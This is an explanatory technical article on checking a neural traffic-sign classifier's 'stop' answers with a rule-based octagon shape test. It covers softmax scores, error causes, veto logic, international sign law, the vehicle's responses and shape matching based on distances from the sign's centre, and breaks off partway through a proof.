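# Pairing a neural traffic-sign classifier with a rule-based shape check

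## Why a traffic-sign classifier might need a second check

Traffic-sign recognition is the automatic reading of road signs from camera images. Driver-assistance systems use it to warn drivers of signs ahead, and self-driving cars use it to decide what to do. It usually relies on a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples instead of following written instructions. Such networks read signs very well on average, but nobody can list in advance which images they will misread. One proposed remedy adds to the network a short conventional routine that checks the sign's outline. Doran and Veljanovska (2024) developed this approach for the stop sign in *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee*. Their system accepts the answer "stop" only if the routine has found an octagon.

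Suppose a car approaches a junction at 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second. Its camera captures something red, and the network outputs "stop" with a score of 99%. If the object is a stop sign and the car drives on, it enters the junction without stopping. If the object is a petrol-station board and the car brakes hard, the driver behind may run into it. The car's designer cannot tell from the score how often answers with a 99% score are wrong.

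### From pixels to a score

The network in this example is a classifier: it assigns a sign class, such as "stop", to an image. Most sign classifiers are convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists the layers of one that is small enough to walk through. Its input is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 3,072 numbers. The first layer slides 16 filters across the image. Each filter is a 3-by-3 patch of weights, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, write the operation as

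$$f^{(l)}_{i,j}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{m,n}W^{(l)}_{m,n}\,f^{(l-1)}_{i+m,\,j+n}+b^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here $f^{(l)}_{i,j}$ is the value at position $(i,j)$ in layer $l$, $W$ holds the filter's weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that, in the small network, replaces negative values with zero. For example, a filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right responds to vertical edges.

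After the filters, a pooling step averages each 2-by-2 block, which halves the width and height. A second layer of 32 filters combines the edges and patches from the first into larger patterns, and another pooling step leaves 2,048 numbers. Two final layers convert these into 43 raw scores, one for each class of sign. Training sets the network's roughly 273,000 weights by making small, repeated corrections on labelled images.

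The percentage comes from one last formula, the softmax, which turns the raw scores $z$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A softmax score measures how far one class leads the others, although it looks like a probability and people tend to read it as one. If an image has a raw score of 8.3 for "stop" and zero for the other 42 classes, softmax gives "stop" 99%. Doubling every raw score the network produces raises this to above 99.999%, yet the network makes the same decisions on every image, with the same mistakes. And since the 43 scores must add up to 100%, one class still scores highest, possibly by a wide margin, when the image shows a petrol-station board, which belongs to none of the classes.

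A score of 99% is the probability of being right only if 99 in 100 of the images that score 99% show the sign in question. Whether that holds depends on the images. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, averaged the outputs of 25 networks on 12,569 sign images and got 68 wrong. Most of the wrong answers had low scores, so the score was useful for catching errors. Rejecting the 6.67% of images that scored below 0.94 left one error, a sign that the networks misread with high confidence. However, the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

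A classifier's accuracy can fall sharply on unfamiliar images. One classifier in *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) got 92.6% of its test set right but only 58.5% of a set of real-world samples. A second round of training raised the real-world figure to 93.1%. The softmax formula was the same throughout. A designer who had used the test set to work out how often a 99% score was correct would have had no grounds for relying on that figure on the road.

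### What makes the answer wrong

A wrong "stop" can have quite different causes, and the remedy depends on which one is at work.

The most common cause of error is probably functional insufficiency, which means that the system works as its developers built it, but its design or training does not cover the situation. For example, a classifier might mistake a distant no-entry sign, red with a white bar and only 20 by 20 pixels in the image, for a stop sign. Every network that Zhao and colleagues tested was less accurate on small images. ResNet50, a standard CNN, fell from 92.6% on their full test set to 87.7% on signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. Mukhometzianov and Wang (2017), in *Review. Machine Learning Techniques for Traffic Sign Detection*, list more conditions that cause problems, including motion blur, faded paint, bent signs, and other objects with the colour, shape and size of a sign.

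A random hardware fault is a physical error that makes a correct program compute a wrong value. For example, radiation might flip a bit in the processor while the network is multiplying, causing one raw score to jump and the network to classify a clearly visible speed-limit sign as "stop". The network would classify the same image correctly a moment later.

The third possibility is deliberate manipulation. Someone alters a sign, or the image of it, so that a person still sees a speed limit but the classifier outputs "stop". In *Attention-Guided Lightweight CNN-Transformer Fusion for Real-Time Traffic Sign Recognition in Adverse Environments*, Devgan, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested their network against an attack that changes each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. They report 52.8% robustness, which normally means the share of attacked images the network still classifies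 correctly, and they consider this a strong result.

Running the network twice and comparing the results, known as redundant execution, catches a hardware fault that affects only one run. It can miss a fault that affects both. For example, if a bit flips in a stored weight, both runs read the corrupted weight and produce the same wrong answer. A second run also can't detect errors caused by functional insufficiency or manipulation, because the same weights applied to the same pixels give the same result.

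Running a different network does better. Cireşan and colleagues report that combining several networks reduced errors by 30 to 40%. If the networks had failed independently, combining them would have removed nearly all the errors. Much of what confuses one network evidently confuses the next, as one would expect when both have learned the same task from the same images. This is the argument for a second check that involves no training.

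### The veto rule

The classifier is paired with a shape check, a rule-based routine that decides whether the outline in the image has the required shape. The classifier can name any sign, and the shape check applies only when it answers "stop". Under this veto rule, the system accepts "stop" only if the shape check finds an octagon. Doran and Veljanovska chose the stop sign because its shape conveys the same message as its colour and lettering. They would accept answers that matter less for safety, such as a parking prohibition, without any check.

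The system can make a false stop, where it reports a stop sign that is not there, or a missed stop, where it fails to report one that is. The pair reports a stop sign only when the classifier does, so we know without any experiment that it can never produce more false stops than the classifier alone, or fewer missed stops. If the classifier mistakes a stop sign for a no-entry sign, the veto rule cannot correct the error. If the classifier is right but the shape check fails to find the octagon, the pair misses a sign that the classifier alone would have reported.

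The case for the veto rule therefore depends on how many false stops it prevents for each real stop sign it causes the system to miss. Doran and Veljanovska do not measure this. They report on the design's feasibility and running time.

### Deterministic, explainable, reliably executed, correct

Advocates of rule-based checks praise them for several properties that are easy to confuse. Doran and Veljanovska, for example, describe the results of their shape check as deterministic and "fully explainable", and they want it to run on reliable arithmetic. A check can have all of these properties and still give the wrong answer.

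A routine is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. This does little to distinguish the shape check from a trained CNN, which is normally deterministic too, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. A deterministic routine can also be wrong about the same image every time.

A system is explainable if a person can follow the steps from input to output. With the shape check, an engineer can trace an outline, count its corners and see why the check gave its result. Nobody can get a comparable account from the neural classifier's 273,000 weights, even though every multiplication can be inspected.

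It is reliably executed if the processor did the arithmetic correctly. Redundant execution supports that claim, and the claim covers nothing beyond the arithmetic.

An answer is correct if it matches what is on the road. Suppose a branch hangs over one corner of a stop sign. The shape check traces the visible outline, finds seven clean corners and a ragged edge, and returns "no octagon". It will return the same result for this image tomorrow, an engineer can print out the measurements and point to the missing corner, and the processor did each multiplication twice and got matching products. But the junction does have a stop sign, and under the veto rule the car does not report it.

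A shape check can also confirm a wrong classification. A stop sign for oncoming traffic shows its grey back to the car, and the back is also an octagon. Doran and Veljanovska note that the shape is recognisable from both sides, and that the colour is what makes the sign relevant to the approaching driver. If the classifier wrongly outputs "stop" for the grey back, a check that tests only the outline will confirm it, because it correctly detects an octagon but cannot establish whether a stop sign is facing the car.

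The shape check follows a definite rule, so its developers can work out in advance many of the conditions that will make it fail. For example, they can predict that an overhanging branch will cause problems for a routine that counts corners. No one can list the classifier's failure conditions with equal confidence.

### Rule-based sign reading and the GTSRB record

Rules of this sort are older than the neural networks they would now check. Mukhometzianov and Wang date the first research on automatic sign reading to 1984 and the first use of machine learning in it to 1989. Islam and Kabir (2026), in *Vision-Based Lane Following and Traffic Sign Recognition for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Vehicles*, recount that early classifiers mostly looked for particular colours or shapes. A program might keep only the pixels that were red enough, mark the places where brightness changed sharply, and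 test whether the marks formed a circle or a triangle. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, describe colour thresholds and edge filters as still widely used in driving research generally in the late 1990s. The weakness of these methods was that somebody had to choose every threshold by hand, and a threshold for red that works at noon works poorly at dusk or on a faded sign.

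Older methods and neural networks were compared on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which began as a competition in 2011. It holds more than 50,000 images in 43 classes, of which 12,630 form the official test set. In a table of earlier results, *Total Recall* (2018) lists 96.14% for a random forest (an older learning method in which many decision trees vote), 98.31% for an early CNN and 98.84% for human readers. The 25 networks of Cireşan and colleagues reached 99.46%, with half as many errors as people made. The best figure in *Localized Traffic Sign Detection with Multi-scale Deconvolution Networks* (2018) is 99.65%.

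Current accuracies are hardly different from those older ones, and they leave little room to tell good networks apart on this benchmark. Yildiz, Meng and Swash (2026), in *Optimizing AI-Based Traffic Sign Recognition in Electric Vehicles with GELU-Activated CNNs*, report 99.75% on the official test set, or about 32 wrong images. They also cite 99.85% for a 2022 network trained on a mixture of datasets, and Devgan and colleagues cite 99.84% for another network. The last two figures are second-hand, and a tenth of a percentage point is only 13 images, so it would be unwise to name a record holder.

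A score of 99.75% on GTSRB also doesn't measure false stops caused by objects that are not signs, such as the petrol-station board, because each image contains exactly one traffic sign, already cut out of the scene. The images are German, and most entrants trained on German images. When Zhao and colleagues removed all German signs from the training data of 19 models, the models scored between 90% and 95% on GTSRB. Unfamiliar signs may not account for the whole drop, because the models had 454 classes to choose from instead of 43.

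Hand-written rules might help to fill this gap. They no longer have to find and name every sign, only to confirm or reject a network's answer. Rezaei (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features*, tried this with ten classes of sign. The shape check reduces the region marked by the network to a black-and-white silhouette, compares it with a stored template for the predicted class, and can reject the prediction if the two do not match. Mean average precision, a common detection score that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.680 to 0.713, and the running time grew by under 2%.

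This result is encouraging, but the evidence is modest. The test set had only 300 images, made by blending sign pictures into street scenes, and none of the ten classes was the stop sign. The thresholds for a match came from the experimental data, which may make the result look better than it is. Mean average precision also combines false detections and missed signs into one figure, so the gain of 0.033 can't show how many correct answers the check rejected.

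## Choosing the signs to check and writing the rule

Rezaei's shape check covered ten classes of sign, while the stop-sign design covers one. Before writing any code, a designer has to decide which classes to check, based on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether the sign's outline helps to expose it. Doran and Veljanovska similarly consider their own design feasible only where much of the classifier's output doesn't have to be dependable and some feature of the rest can be checked reliably.

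### Harm from false reports and missed signs

The 43 classes of GTSRB are a convenient list to start from. *GTSRB Visual Key* (Johns, 2025) gives the name and picture of each one. The classes include eight speed limits, a range of warnings, several prohibitions, the mandatory directions, and the signs that show who goes first at a junction. For each class, the designer asks what the car would do if the system reported a sign that was not there or missed one that was.

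For the stop sign, the main risk of a false report is a rear-end collision. The risk of a miss depends on the junction, and junctions with stop signs tend to be dangerous. Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, as published in Estonia's official gazette, Riigi Teataja, authorities in member states put up a stop sign only where they think it advisable to make drivers stop, particularly because of poor visibility. In the United States, under the Federal Highway Administration's national manual of traffic signs, *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), engineers should consider a stop sign where drivers have to stop to see crossing traffic properly, or where a four-way junction has had three or more crashes in a year that a stop sign might have prevented. A car that misses a stop sign may therefore be entering a junction where it can't see crossing traffic in time.

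For the "priority road" sign, which gives drivers the right of way at the junctions ahead, a false report is more harmful than a miss, unlike for the stop sign. A false report can make the car drive as if it had the right of way when it does not, while a miss only makes it too cautious. A veto rule reduces false reports but causes more misses, so judged by harm alone, it suits the priority sign better than the stop sign.

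Many other classes matter for safety too. A car that reads a 30 km/h limit as 80 may drive far too fast, and one that misses a "no entry" sign may meet traffic head-on. Doran and Veljanovska give the parking prohibition as an example of a class that needs no check. This seems right, because a false report makes the car look for another space, and a miss might get its owner fined. However, GTSRB has no parking prohibition class, and few of its classes are as harmless to misread.

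### Counting the shapes

The next step is to sort the classes by outline. The table follows the standard German designs. Johns notes that signs on the road may differ in shape or colour from the pictures.

| Outline | GTSRB classes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Speed limits, overtaking bans and the signs that end them; "no vehicles", the lorry ban and "no entry"; mandatory directions | 25 |
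| Triangle, point up | Warnings, including "right-of-way at next intersection" | 15 |
| Octagon | Stop | 1 |
| Triangle, point down | Yield | 1 |
| Diamond | Priority road | 1 |

Three of the 43 classes have a unique shape, and the other 40 share theirs with other classes. If the classifier wrongly outputs "stop", an accurate shape check will always expose the error, because no other class is an octagon. If it wrongly outputs "80 km/h limit", a check for a circle will miss the error whenever the sign belongs to one of the 24 other circular classes. These include the 30 km/h limit, which looks much more like an 80 km/h sign than a yield sign does.

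The designer leaves some classes unchecked because errors in them do little harm, and others, such as speed limits, because their shape doesn't help verify them. Adding a shape check for stop signs does not make speed-limit classifications more reliable.

The count covers classes rather than signs on the road, and some classes are much more frequent than others, as Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues point out in *The German traffic sign recognition benchmark*. GTSRB also omits some German signs, including "end of priority road". That sign is a diamond too, so a check that finds a diamond cannot tell whether the car's priority is continuing or ending. For the yield sign, the check would have to determine which way the triangle points, since 15 other classes have the same outline inverted. Under the Vienna Convention, the yield sign's downward-pointing triangle is also used with an extra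 panel below it to give advance warning of a yield or stop sign further on. The octagon is the simplest of the three to write a rule for.

### The logic of the two rules

The veto rule rests on the premise that every stop sign is an octagon. Write $S$ for "this object is a stop sign" and $O$ for "this object is an octagon". The premise and its logical equivalent are

$$S \Rightarrow O \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg O \Rightarrow \neg S$$

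An object that is not an octagon cannot be a stop sign, so the system may reject the answer "stop". For example, about 100 metres before a junction, a driver may pass the Vienna Convention's advance warning, a triangle above a rectangular panel with the word "STOP" and the distance. A classifier that relies on the lettering might output "stop". The veto rule would reject that answer because the sign is not an octagon, which would prevent the car from stopping 100 metres too early.

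The premise does not allow the opposite inference. If the shape check finds an octagon, it has ruled out circles and triangles, but it has not proved that the object is a stop sign. That would take a different premise, that every octagon is a stop sign:

$$O \Rightarrow S$$

This premise supports the reverse rule, which treats an object as a possible stop sign if the shape check finds an octagon but the classifier outputs something other than "stop". Unlike the veto rule, the reverse rule can recover a stop sign that the classifier has misread, for example as "no entry". A system can use both rules because they apply to different combinations of results from the classifier and the shape check.

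The first premise is easier to defend than the second because authorities make stop signs and the law specifies their shape, while anyone can make an octagon. For example, a shop's octagonal advertising board is a counterexample to the second premise but doesn't affect the first. This is why the reverse rule refers only to a "possible" stop sign.

Different errors in the shape check also affect each rule. The veto rule goes wrong when the routine misses an octagon, while the reverse rule goes wrong when the routine finds one that isn't there, perhaps by mistaking a blurred circle for an octagon. A stricter routine therefore helps the reverse rule but harms the veto rule, and a more lenient one does the opposite.

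A third output, "cannot tell", eases this conflict. If the routine scores each outline from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to an octagon, the designer might set it to return "octagon" above 0.8, "no octagon" below 0.3, and "cannot tell" in between. The reverse rule then applies only to clear octagons, and the system rejects "stop" only when the outline is clearly something else. Small images will often return "cannot tell". The benchmark's organisers left a margin around each sign so that edge-based methods could work, but the images go down to 15 by 15 pixels, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *GTSRB dataset*. Even if a stop sign filled an image of that size, each side would be only about six pixels long.

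The veto rule is usually written as "accept the answer 'stop' only if the shape check finds an octagon". This rejects "stop" both when the routine finds another shape and when it cannot tell. The fact that stop signs are octagons justifies only the first rejection, because an unreadable outline is no evidence that the object is not an octagon. Doran and Veljanovska adopt this stricter version. A designer who follows them should know that rejecting "stop" in the second case is a decision to prefer missed stops to false ones.

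### Testing the premises against the law

US law supports both premises. In its table of sign shapes, FHWA reserves the octagon for the stop sign and requires every stop sign to be an octagon. It also forbids authorities to show a stop sign on an electronic message board, whose outline would be different. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* lists later corrections and editorial changes, so a designer should use the table in the revised manual.

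Even in the United States, not every octagonal sign is a stop sign. Workers who direct traffic at roadworks carry an octagonal paddle with "STOP" on one face and "SLOW" on the other. It is safer to assume that every stop sign is octagonal, but the outline the camera sees may include more than the metal plate. Another sign on the back of the same post may stick out beyond the octagon's edge. FHWA advises against this and suggests separate posts, a larger octagon or a higher mounting, but this guidance isn't binding, so some octagons will have a corner of another sign showing behind them. FHWA also requires a small red "ALL-WAY" plaque below the octagon where drivers from every direction have to stop. A routine that traces the edge of the red area might merge the plaque and the octagon into one shape with too many corners.

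Under the Vienna Convention, whether the first premise holds depends on the country. Article 10 of the text in Riigi Teataja requires each state to notify the UN Secretary-General whether it has chosen model B,2a or B,2b for its stop sign. Model B,2a is a red octagon, and model B,2b is a circle with a red border around a downward-pointing red triangle with the word "stop". In a state that uses the circular model, an octagon check would reject every correct "stop" classification. Austria's reservation to the treaty, in the UN Treaty Collection, refers to B,2a, which suggests that Austria chose the octagon. The circular sign may now be rare, since the map in AARoads Wiki's *Stop sign* has a category for countries that have changed from circles to octagons. But the treaty still permits it, and old signs may stay up for years after a country changes its design.

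Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing down, so neither premise is useful there. A car with a German shape check would reject every stop sign there, however well its classifier had learned Japanese signs. The rule for Japan would have to check for a triangle.

The other shapes also vary between countries. UNECE's *Proposal for amendments to Annex 1 and 3* (2021), from the UN's economic commission for Europe, describes two models for danger warnings: a triangle with a red border, and a yellow square standing on one corner. In a country that uses the yellow square, a diamond outline does not identify the "priority road" sign. In the United States, diamonds are warnings and speed limits are rectangles, while the circle, which covers 25 classes in GTSRB, is used only for the sign that warns of a railway crossing ahead. American shape checks could therefore cover some signs that German ones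 can't. The designer has to repeat the count for every country where the car will be sold, and a car that crosses borders must determine which country it is in before it applies a rule.

### What the car does with each answer

The classifier outputs either "stop" or something else, and the shape check has three possible results, so there are six combinations. Doran and Veljanovska define only whether the system accepts the answer "stop". The car also needs a defined action for when the system does not accept it.

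| Classifier | Shape check | What the car could do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | Octagon | Accept the answer and brake normally | A false stop if the octagon is not a stop sign, or is one for other traffic |
| "Stop" | No octagon | Slow down gently, check more frames and consult a map before rejecting the answer | A missed stop if the shape check is wrong; a short delay if it is right |
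| "Stop" | Cannot tell | Slow down, and stop unless later frames clearly show another shape | Some false stops that the strict veto rule would prevent |
| Not "stop" | Octagon | Treat the object as a possible stop sign: slow down, check more frames and consult a map | Needless slowing for octagonal boards and misread circles |
| Not "stop" | No octagon | Accept the classifier's answer | A missed stop if both are wrong, with no disagreement to reveal it |
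| Not "stop" | Cannot tell | Accept the classifier's answer for now and keep checking | A missed stop if the classifier is wrong and the outline never becomes clear |

The car can't slow down for every combination. Most distant signs are too small for the shape check to read, and most of them are not stop signs, so the last row of the table will come up constantly. A car that braked each time would drive very slowly on any street with many signs. Slowing down makes more sense when the classifier outputs "stop" or the shape check finds a clear octagon, because either result is evidence of a stop sign.

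Waiting for more frames has almost no downside at first. The sign looks twice as wide in the image at half the distance, so an outline that was unreadable at 60 metres may be clear at 30. Ruhr University Bochum supplies 30 training images of each physical sign, which gives an idea of how many views a camera can collect. But more frames won't help if a branch covers one corner of the sign in all of them.

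There is also a deadline. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 km/h, a car braking comfortably at 3 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop. If the system first reads the sign 60 metres before the stopping point, it has 28 metres, or about 2 seconds, to confirm the reading before the car must start braking. A camera that takes 10 frames a second would supply 20 more images in that time. Waiting for further frames after that means braking harder. With 12 metres left, the car needs to brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop.

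If the car brakes gently to 30 km/h as soon as the classifier and the shape check disagree, it has about 5 seconds instead of 2 before it must begin its final braking. From that speed, it can stop comfortably in only 12 metres. If there is no stop sign, the car has lost a few seconds. The driver behind may be annoyed, but gentle braking is much less likely to cause a collision than a sudden stop.

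A map can settle some disagreements. If it records a stop sign at the junction ahead, the car has good reason to stop even if the shape check finds no octagon. A sign's absence from the map is weaker evidence, because someone may have put the sign up since the last survey. FHWA allows portable stop signs only in emergencies and at temporary traffic controls such as roadworks, where a map is likely to be out of date.

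Handing over to the driver works only if someone is ready to take over. In a driver-assistance system, the driver is already steering and watching the road, so the system can show an uncertain warning and leave the decision to them. Two seconds is too short for someone who has been reading a book to take over, and a car without a driver has nobody to hand over to. Doran and Veljanovska discuss a similar problem with hardware faults. When the processor of an anti-lock braking system detects a fault, it generally resets, and the driver goes on braking without it. They argue that in many applications a reset is not an appropriate response to one error, and the same applies to handing over after one rejected sign.

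### Why rejecting an answer is not a safe action

A car moving at 50 km/h has no safe state, because both braking and driving on can cause a collision. A factory press, by contrast, can stop if its guard sensor gives a doubtful reading, and the worst result is lost production.

If the system discards the classifier's answer whenever the shape check fails, it treats a possible stop sign as no sign. Suppose the classifier outputs "stop" and the shape check returns "no octagon". Once the answer is discarded, the speed controller receives no sign, so the car continues at 50 km/h, as it would on an open road. Using the classifier's second choice instead may be worse. If that choice is "priority road", the car will proceed as though other drivers had to give way to it.

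The program should therefore report "possible stop sign" as a separate answer with its own response. The designer also has to decide in advance what the car does if it reaches its braking deadline and the two parts still disagree. If the car always stops, the shape check prevents no false stops and only makes them gentler. If the car always drives on, it misses the same stops as it would under the veto rule. The better default depends on how often each part is wrong and how bad each kind of error is.

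The default could depend on the map, so that the car stops if there is a junction ahead and otherwise drives on. A red petrol-station board beside an open stretch of road would then slow the car briefly without stopping it. At a junction, the car would stop for a sign with a branch across one corner, even though the shape check had counted only seven corners. It would also stop for a petrol-station board there. On the open road, it would drive past a portable stop sign at roadworks if the shape check failed to find the octagon.

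## Recognising an octagon by explicit steps

Both rules depend on a routine that can tell an octagon from other shapes in a camera image. Doran and Veljanovska's routine, built from standard parts, finds the edges in the image, follows the outline of the sign, and measures the distance from the sign's centre to its outline in each direction. It then converts these distances into a short string of letters and compares the string with a stored one for an octagon. An engineer can work through the whole calculation for one image and see how small the difference is between an octagon and a circle.

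### From pixels to an outline

Veljanovska and Doran (2025), in *Workflow for Safe-AI*, describe the first steps. The routine needs a black-and-white image with clear edges, which they obtain with a Sobel filter. The filter consists of two 3-by-3 patches of fixed weights:

$$G_x=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad G_y=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2&-1\\0&0&0\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The program slides both patches across a grey version of the image, multiplying and adding as the first layer of a CNN does. The first patch gives a large result where brightness changes from left to right, and the second where it changes from top to bottom. Writing $g_x$ and $g_y$ for the two results at a pixel, the strength of the edge there is

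$$g=\sqrt{g_x^2+g_y^2}$$

Suppose the white border of a stop sign has a brightness of 220 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the trees behind it have a brightness of 60. Where the border runs vertically, the edge strength is (1 + 2 + 1) × (220 − 60) = 640. Where the brightness is uniform, the positive and negative weights cancel and the edge strength is zero. The program then turns each pixel white if its edge strength is above a threshold, say 200, and black otherwise.

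Someone has to choose this threshold, as with the early sign readers. If the sky behind the sign has a brightness of 200, the outer edge of the border has a strength of only 80 and falls below the threshold. The routine can still use the boundary between the white border and the red face, which is also an octagon. A mixed background is harder to handle. With trees on one side and sky on the other, the traced line may follow the outer edge of the border for half the sign and the inner edge for the rest, with a jump where it switches between them.

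The routine extracts the outline by starting at one edge pixel and moving from neighbour to neighbour until it returns to the start. A stop sign contains several closed lines, including those around its letters, so the routine should keep the outermost one. It also has to bridge small gaps, since a broken line never returns to its starting point.

### The distance from the centre

The centre of the outline, or centroid, is the average position of its points. From there, the routine measures the distance $r_i$ to the outline in each of $n$ directions:

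$$r_i=\sqrt{(x_i-\bar x)^2+(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $(\bar x,\bar y)$ is the centroid and $(x_i,y_i)$ is the point where the outline crosses direction $i$. With $n=160$, the directions are 2.25° apart. The result is a list of numbers in a fixed order, like hourly temperatures, so methods designed for time series also work on it.

Wei, Keogh and colleagues, in *Efficiently Finding Unusual Shapes in Large Image Databases*, use the same kind of series to find the most unusual shape in a collection, such as a damaged wing among 32,028 images of fruit-fly wings. They also used it to identify shapes in four public collections. On three of them, it gave fewer errors than the best published results from more complicated descriptions, for example 13.3% instead of 17.8% on Swedish leaves. Its error rates ranged from 4.4% to 27.5%. These figures support the choice of method, but they do not indicate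 how reliable a stop-sign check would be, because telling many similar leaves apart is a different task from recognising an octagon.

How well the series can reveal an octagon depends on how much the distance varies. Take a regular figure with $n_s$ sides and a distance $R$ from the centre to each corner. A line from the centre to the middle of a side meets that side at a right angle. Together with the line to the nearest corner, it forms a right-angled triangle whose angle at the centre is 180°/$n_s$. The shortest distance is therefore

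$$r_{\min}=R\cos\!\left(\frac{180^\circ}{n_s}\right)$$

| Shape | Shortest distance | Variation, as a share of $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.50 $R$ | 50% |
| Square | 0.71 $R$ | 29% |
| Octagon | 0.92 $R$ | 7.6% |
| Circle | $R$ | None |

A triangle produces three tall peaks, an octagon produces eight low ones, and a circle produces a flat line. An octagon is easy to tell from a triangle, but telling it from a circle, the outline of 25 of the 43 GTSRB classes, means detecting that 7.6% difference. Doran and Veljanovska plot the series for one slightly angled GTSRB stop sign, and all eight corners are clearly visible. They would be less clear in a smaller or blurrier image.

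### Turning the distances into letters

The routine shortens the series with Symbolic Aggregate Approximation (SAX), which Lin, Keogh and colleagues (2003) introduced in *A Symbolic Representation of Time Series, with Implications for Streaming Algorithms* as a way to search large collections of time series quickly.

The first step is normalisation. The routine subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the series from every distance and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures the typical spread around the mean:

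$$z_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

This removes the effect of size, so a stop sign gives the same series at 10 metres as at 20, apart from the loss of detail. For an ideal octagon, $\sigma$ is about 2.2% of $R$.

The routine then divides the series into $w$ equal segments and replaces each segment with its average:

$$\bar z_j=\frac{w}{n}\sum_{i=\frac{n}{w}(j-1)+1}^{\frac{n}{w}j} z_i$$

With 160 distances and 16 segments, each average covers ten distances. Finally, each average is converted to a letter using breakpoints, which are −0.67, 0 and 0.67 for a four-letter alphabet. An average below −0.67 becomes "a", one from −0.67 up to 0 becomes "b", one from 0 up to 0.67 becomes "c", and anything higher becomes "d". These breakpoints make the four letters equally common if the data follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

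To compare a word $\hat Q$ from the image with a stored word $\hat C$, Lin and colleagues define a distance called MINDIST:

$$\text{MINDIST}(\hat Q,\hat C)=\sqrt{\frac{n}{w}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{w}\text{dist}(\hat q_j,\hat c_j)^2}$$

The function dist is zero for identical letters. It is also zero for neighbouring letters, because "b" and "c" might represent averages of −0.01 and 0.01. For letters further apart, it is the gap between their ranges, which in the four-letter alphabet is 0.67 between "a" and "c" and 1.34 between "a" and "d".

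### Choosing the segments and letters

Too few segments can average out the octagon's corners. The distance series of an octagon repeats every 45°, so if the routine uses eight segments, each one covers exactly one repeat. All eight averages are then the same, wherever the series starts. After normalisation they are all zero, and the word is "cccccccc", the same as for the flat line from a circle.

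Recognising an octagon takes at least 16 segments, one for each corner and one for the middle of each side. With 16, the averages for an ideal octagon alternate between 0.83 and −0.83, and the word is "dadadadadadadada", but only if the segments are centred on the corners. If the series starts 11.25° later, each segment runs from a corner to the middle of a side, and the averages are all zero again. With 32 segments, the corners remain visible wherever the series starts.

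The number of letters matters too. Lin and colleagues tested different settings on 50 sets of time series and recommend an alphabet of five to eight letters. With five letters, the breakpoints are −0.84, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.84. The circle's flat line becomes a row of "c"s, while the octagon's averages of 0.83 and −0.83 become "d" and "b". Both are neighbours of "c", so MINDIST between the two shapes is zero. The averages are also so close to the breakpoints that a little noise could change the letters. With four letters, MINDIST between the shapes is 6.0. Advice based on general time series evidently doesn't suit this shape, and Doran and Veljanovska do not discuss how to choose either number.

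Normalisation causes a further problem with circles. The outline of a round sign is never perfectly round in an image because it follows the pixel grid, so the standard deviation of its distance series is very small but not zero. Dividing by this small number enlarges the irregularities until they have the same overall spread as an octagon's corners. In an example from Lin and colleagues, normalisation raises a single value of 0.0001 in a series with 31 zeros to 5.48. Wei and colleagues show the same effect with two red blood cells, whose distance series are almost flat and nearly identical but look quite different once normalised.

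Both groups solve this with a special rule for nearly flat series. Wei and colleagues leave them unnormalised, while Lin and colleagues give every segment the middle letter. Either way, someone has to choose the threshold for "nearly flat". For a stop sign, it must be below 2.2% of $R$, or the rule would treat the octagon as flat too, but above the irregularities of a circle.

This is easy on a sign 200 pixels wide, where the octagon's standard deviation is about 2.4 pixels and rounding to the nearest pixel produces errors of roughly 0.3 pixels. On a sign 24 pixels wide, the octagon's standard deviation is also about 0.3 pixels, so no limit reliably separates the two shapes. Averaging over segments removes some of the noise, but less than it would if neighbouring pixels' errors were independent. A routine could also use grey levels to locate an edge more precisely than the nearest pixel,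 but converting the image to black and white discards them.

### Rotation

If a sign leans by 10°, its series starts at a different point on the outline, and a direct comparison with the stored series may fail. Wei and colleagues handle this by keeping one series fixed and shifting the other, one position at a time, through a full turn. They calculate the ordinary distance at each shift,

$$D(Q,C)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i-c_i)^2}$$

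and keep the smallest result. With 160 directions, a full turn takes 160 comparisons of 160 numbers each. An octagon looks the same after every eighth of a turn, so 20 shifts are enough. If the routine uses SAX, it should shift the distances before averaging them, which also takes care of the starting-point problem with 16 segments.

The yield sign needs a narrower search, because a routine that tried every rotation would turn a warning triangle upside down and match it to the stored yield sign. A designer could search only a few degrees either way, which would still allow for a bent post.

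### What a large or small MINDIST proves

Lin, Keogh and colleagues (2007), in *Experiencing SAX*, prove that MINDIST is never larger than the true distance between the two normalised series:

$$\text{MINDIST}(\hat Q,\hat C)\le D(Q,C)$$

The proof has two steps. The first compares the original series with their segment averages. Within a segment of $m$ values, write $\bar d$ for the average difference between the two series and $e_i$ for the amount by which each individual difference departs from it. The squared differences then add up to

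$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}(q_i-c_i)^2=m\,\bar d^{\,2}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}e_i^2$$

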